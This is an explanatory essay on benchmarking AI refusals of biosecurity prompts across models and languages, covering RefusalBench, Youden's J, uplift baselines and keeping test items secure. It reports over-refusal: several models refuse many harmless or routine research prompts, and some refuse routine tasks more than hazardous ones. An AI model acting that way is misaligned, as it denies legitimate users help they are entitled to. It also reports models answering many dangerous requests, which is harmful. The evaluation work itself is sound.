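Even perfectly measured refusal rates can rank models wrongly. The table shows some rates from *RefusalBench*. The last column is the refusal rate on the highest-risk prompts minus the rate on matched harmless prompts, which statisticians call Youden's J (usually on a scale from −1 to 1).

| Model | All prompts | Highest-risk prompts | Harmless prompts | Difference in points |
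|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 13.2 |

Kimi has the highest refusal rate but hardly distinguishes dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refuses more than 4.6, but all of the increase is in the two lower-risk groups of prompts, mostly the harmless one. Grok ranks seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate but is the best at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

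Grok's Youden's J doesn't show that it is the safest model, because the measure gives equal weight to refusing a scientist and helping a terrorist. Someone worried about a pandemic might well prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which let none of the highest-risk prompts through. Those prompts also describe plausible research, so how many a model should refuse is debatable. On a separate set of 15 prompts with no legitimate purpose, Gemini refused 96% of the time. Reporting the rates on hazardous and harmless requests side by side is better than combining them.

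The same applies to languages. Suppose the model in the worked example refuses 12% of the harmless twins in English and 2% in Arabic. It then refuses fewer dangerous requests in Arabic, but it is better at telling them apart from harmless ones. Whether that justifies answering four percentage points more of the dangerous requests is a matter of judgment, but a tester who measured only dangerous requests would miss this trade-off.

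*BioSecBench-Refusal* gives another reason for caution. It contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Wintermute and colleagues think that filters were reacting to alarming words rather than to the biology. However, the two sets of tasks were not matched, and the task writers deliberately kept obvious warning signs out of the hazardous set, so the comparison was bound to be difficult for filters.

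A result can also depend heavily on the benchmark. In SecureBio's test, Kimi K2.6 consistently refused only 19% of the dangerous prompts, far below its rate in *RefusalBench*. The two tests used different prompts and may have reached Kimi through different services. Neither figure shows how Kimi handles biology in general, even in English.

The tester should also define refusal before seeing any answers. The *RefusalBench* paper's three descriptions of its main measure differ slightly in whether they include evasive and empty answers. Nine of its 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the highest-risk prompts and gave hedged, partial help with at least 10% of them. If a model hedges more in Arabic than in English, the language gap could depend on whether the tester counts hedged answers as refusals.

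### From refusals to help

Biologists have to grade the Arabic answers to find out whether they matter. In the worked example, the model gives 20 answers in English and 36 in Arabic. If 80% of the English answers are correct, the user gets 16 useful ones. If 75% of the Arabic answers are correct, the user gets 27, and Arabic is more dangerous. If only 25% are correct, the user gets nine, and English is more dangerous even though the model refuses more often in English. The two languages are equally dangerous when about 44% of the Arabic answers are correct.

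To measure uplift rather than just correct answers, the Forum wants testers to build separate baselines in each target language, with the web searches and reference works that a person writing in that language would use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a determined English speaker could have found 12 of the 16 correct answers by searching, while an Arabic speaker could have found only three of the nine. The model then adds four useful answers in English and six in Arabic, which reverses the order again. The baseline should include translation tools, since an Arabic speaker can translate web pages from other languages, and the Forum says that it should also capture the user's expertise and time.

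Some useful knowledge may also exist mainly in languages other than English. A model that draws on Chinese technical literature could help an English speaker in ways that an English-only baseline would miss. Local conditions matter too, because advice that is nearly useless where the law restricts biological materials may be valuable where it doesn't.

Uplift trials are expensive, so it would make sense to measure refusals in every language first, then grade the answers in languages where the refusal rate is much lower than in English, and run uplift trials only in languages where a capable model gives many correct answers.

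### Keeping the items secure

With each extra language, more people and software handle the test requests. The Forum warns that sensitive items can leak through translators, machine-translation services and annotation platforms that nobody has vetted for such material. Garg and colleagues could reasonably use a commercial chatbot to translate harmful requests because the requests came from a public collection. A biology institute that wants to keep its requests secret needs vetted translators on secure computers, and it should run any translation software offline.

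Export controls could be a bigger obstacle to testing in Chinese than in Arabic. The Forum notes that American rules on arms and sensitive technology may restrict who can see the test questions. Some of the best people to check a Mandarin virology question are Chinese scientists, and showing them controlled technical material can count as an export even if they work in the United States. American and Chinese institutes could instead agree on a method, write their own questions and exchange only summary results.

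Secrecy makes the results harder to check. Weidener and colleagues published their main prompts but withheld the 15 with no legitimate purpose. For those, they released each model's results and a cryptographic hash of every prompt, a code that changes if anyone alters the text. Someone with authorised access can use the hashes to confirm that they have the original prompts. Wintermute and colleagues released two example tasks and restricted access to the full set. A hash can't show whether an Arabic translation is good, so an independent specialist should inspect the items and publish an opinion on their quality.

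Besides an overall score, an institute can safely publish counts like those in the worked example, the judge's error rates in each language, the model versions and the test dates, because none of these contain information about biology. The Forum recommends separate results for each language, dialect and category of harm, and wants common standards for disclosing methods and summary results. But detailed categories could show malicious users the subjects where a model's safeguards are weakest. SecureBio withheld the name of the theme on which most models had answered every prompt, and an institute running a multilingual test would need to use similar discretion.

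The Forum is an industry body whose members build the models that such a test would measure. Its case for keeping the items private is strong, but companies also have a commercial reason to withhold embarrassing results. A government institute is therefore a better choice to run the test and decide what to publish. The Forum also sees these institutes as natural partners for work in local languages.

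A gap of four points would be little practical help to a malicious user, so an institute could publish it immediately. If the institute found a gap of forty points, it should tell the developer first and allow a short, fixed period for repairs. This works only for models on the developer's own servers, so an institute should test open-weight models in Arabic and Chinese before their release.
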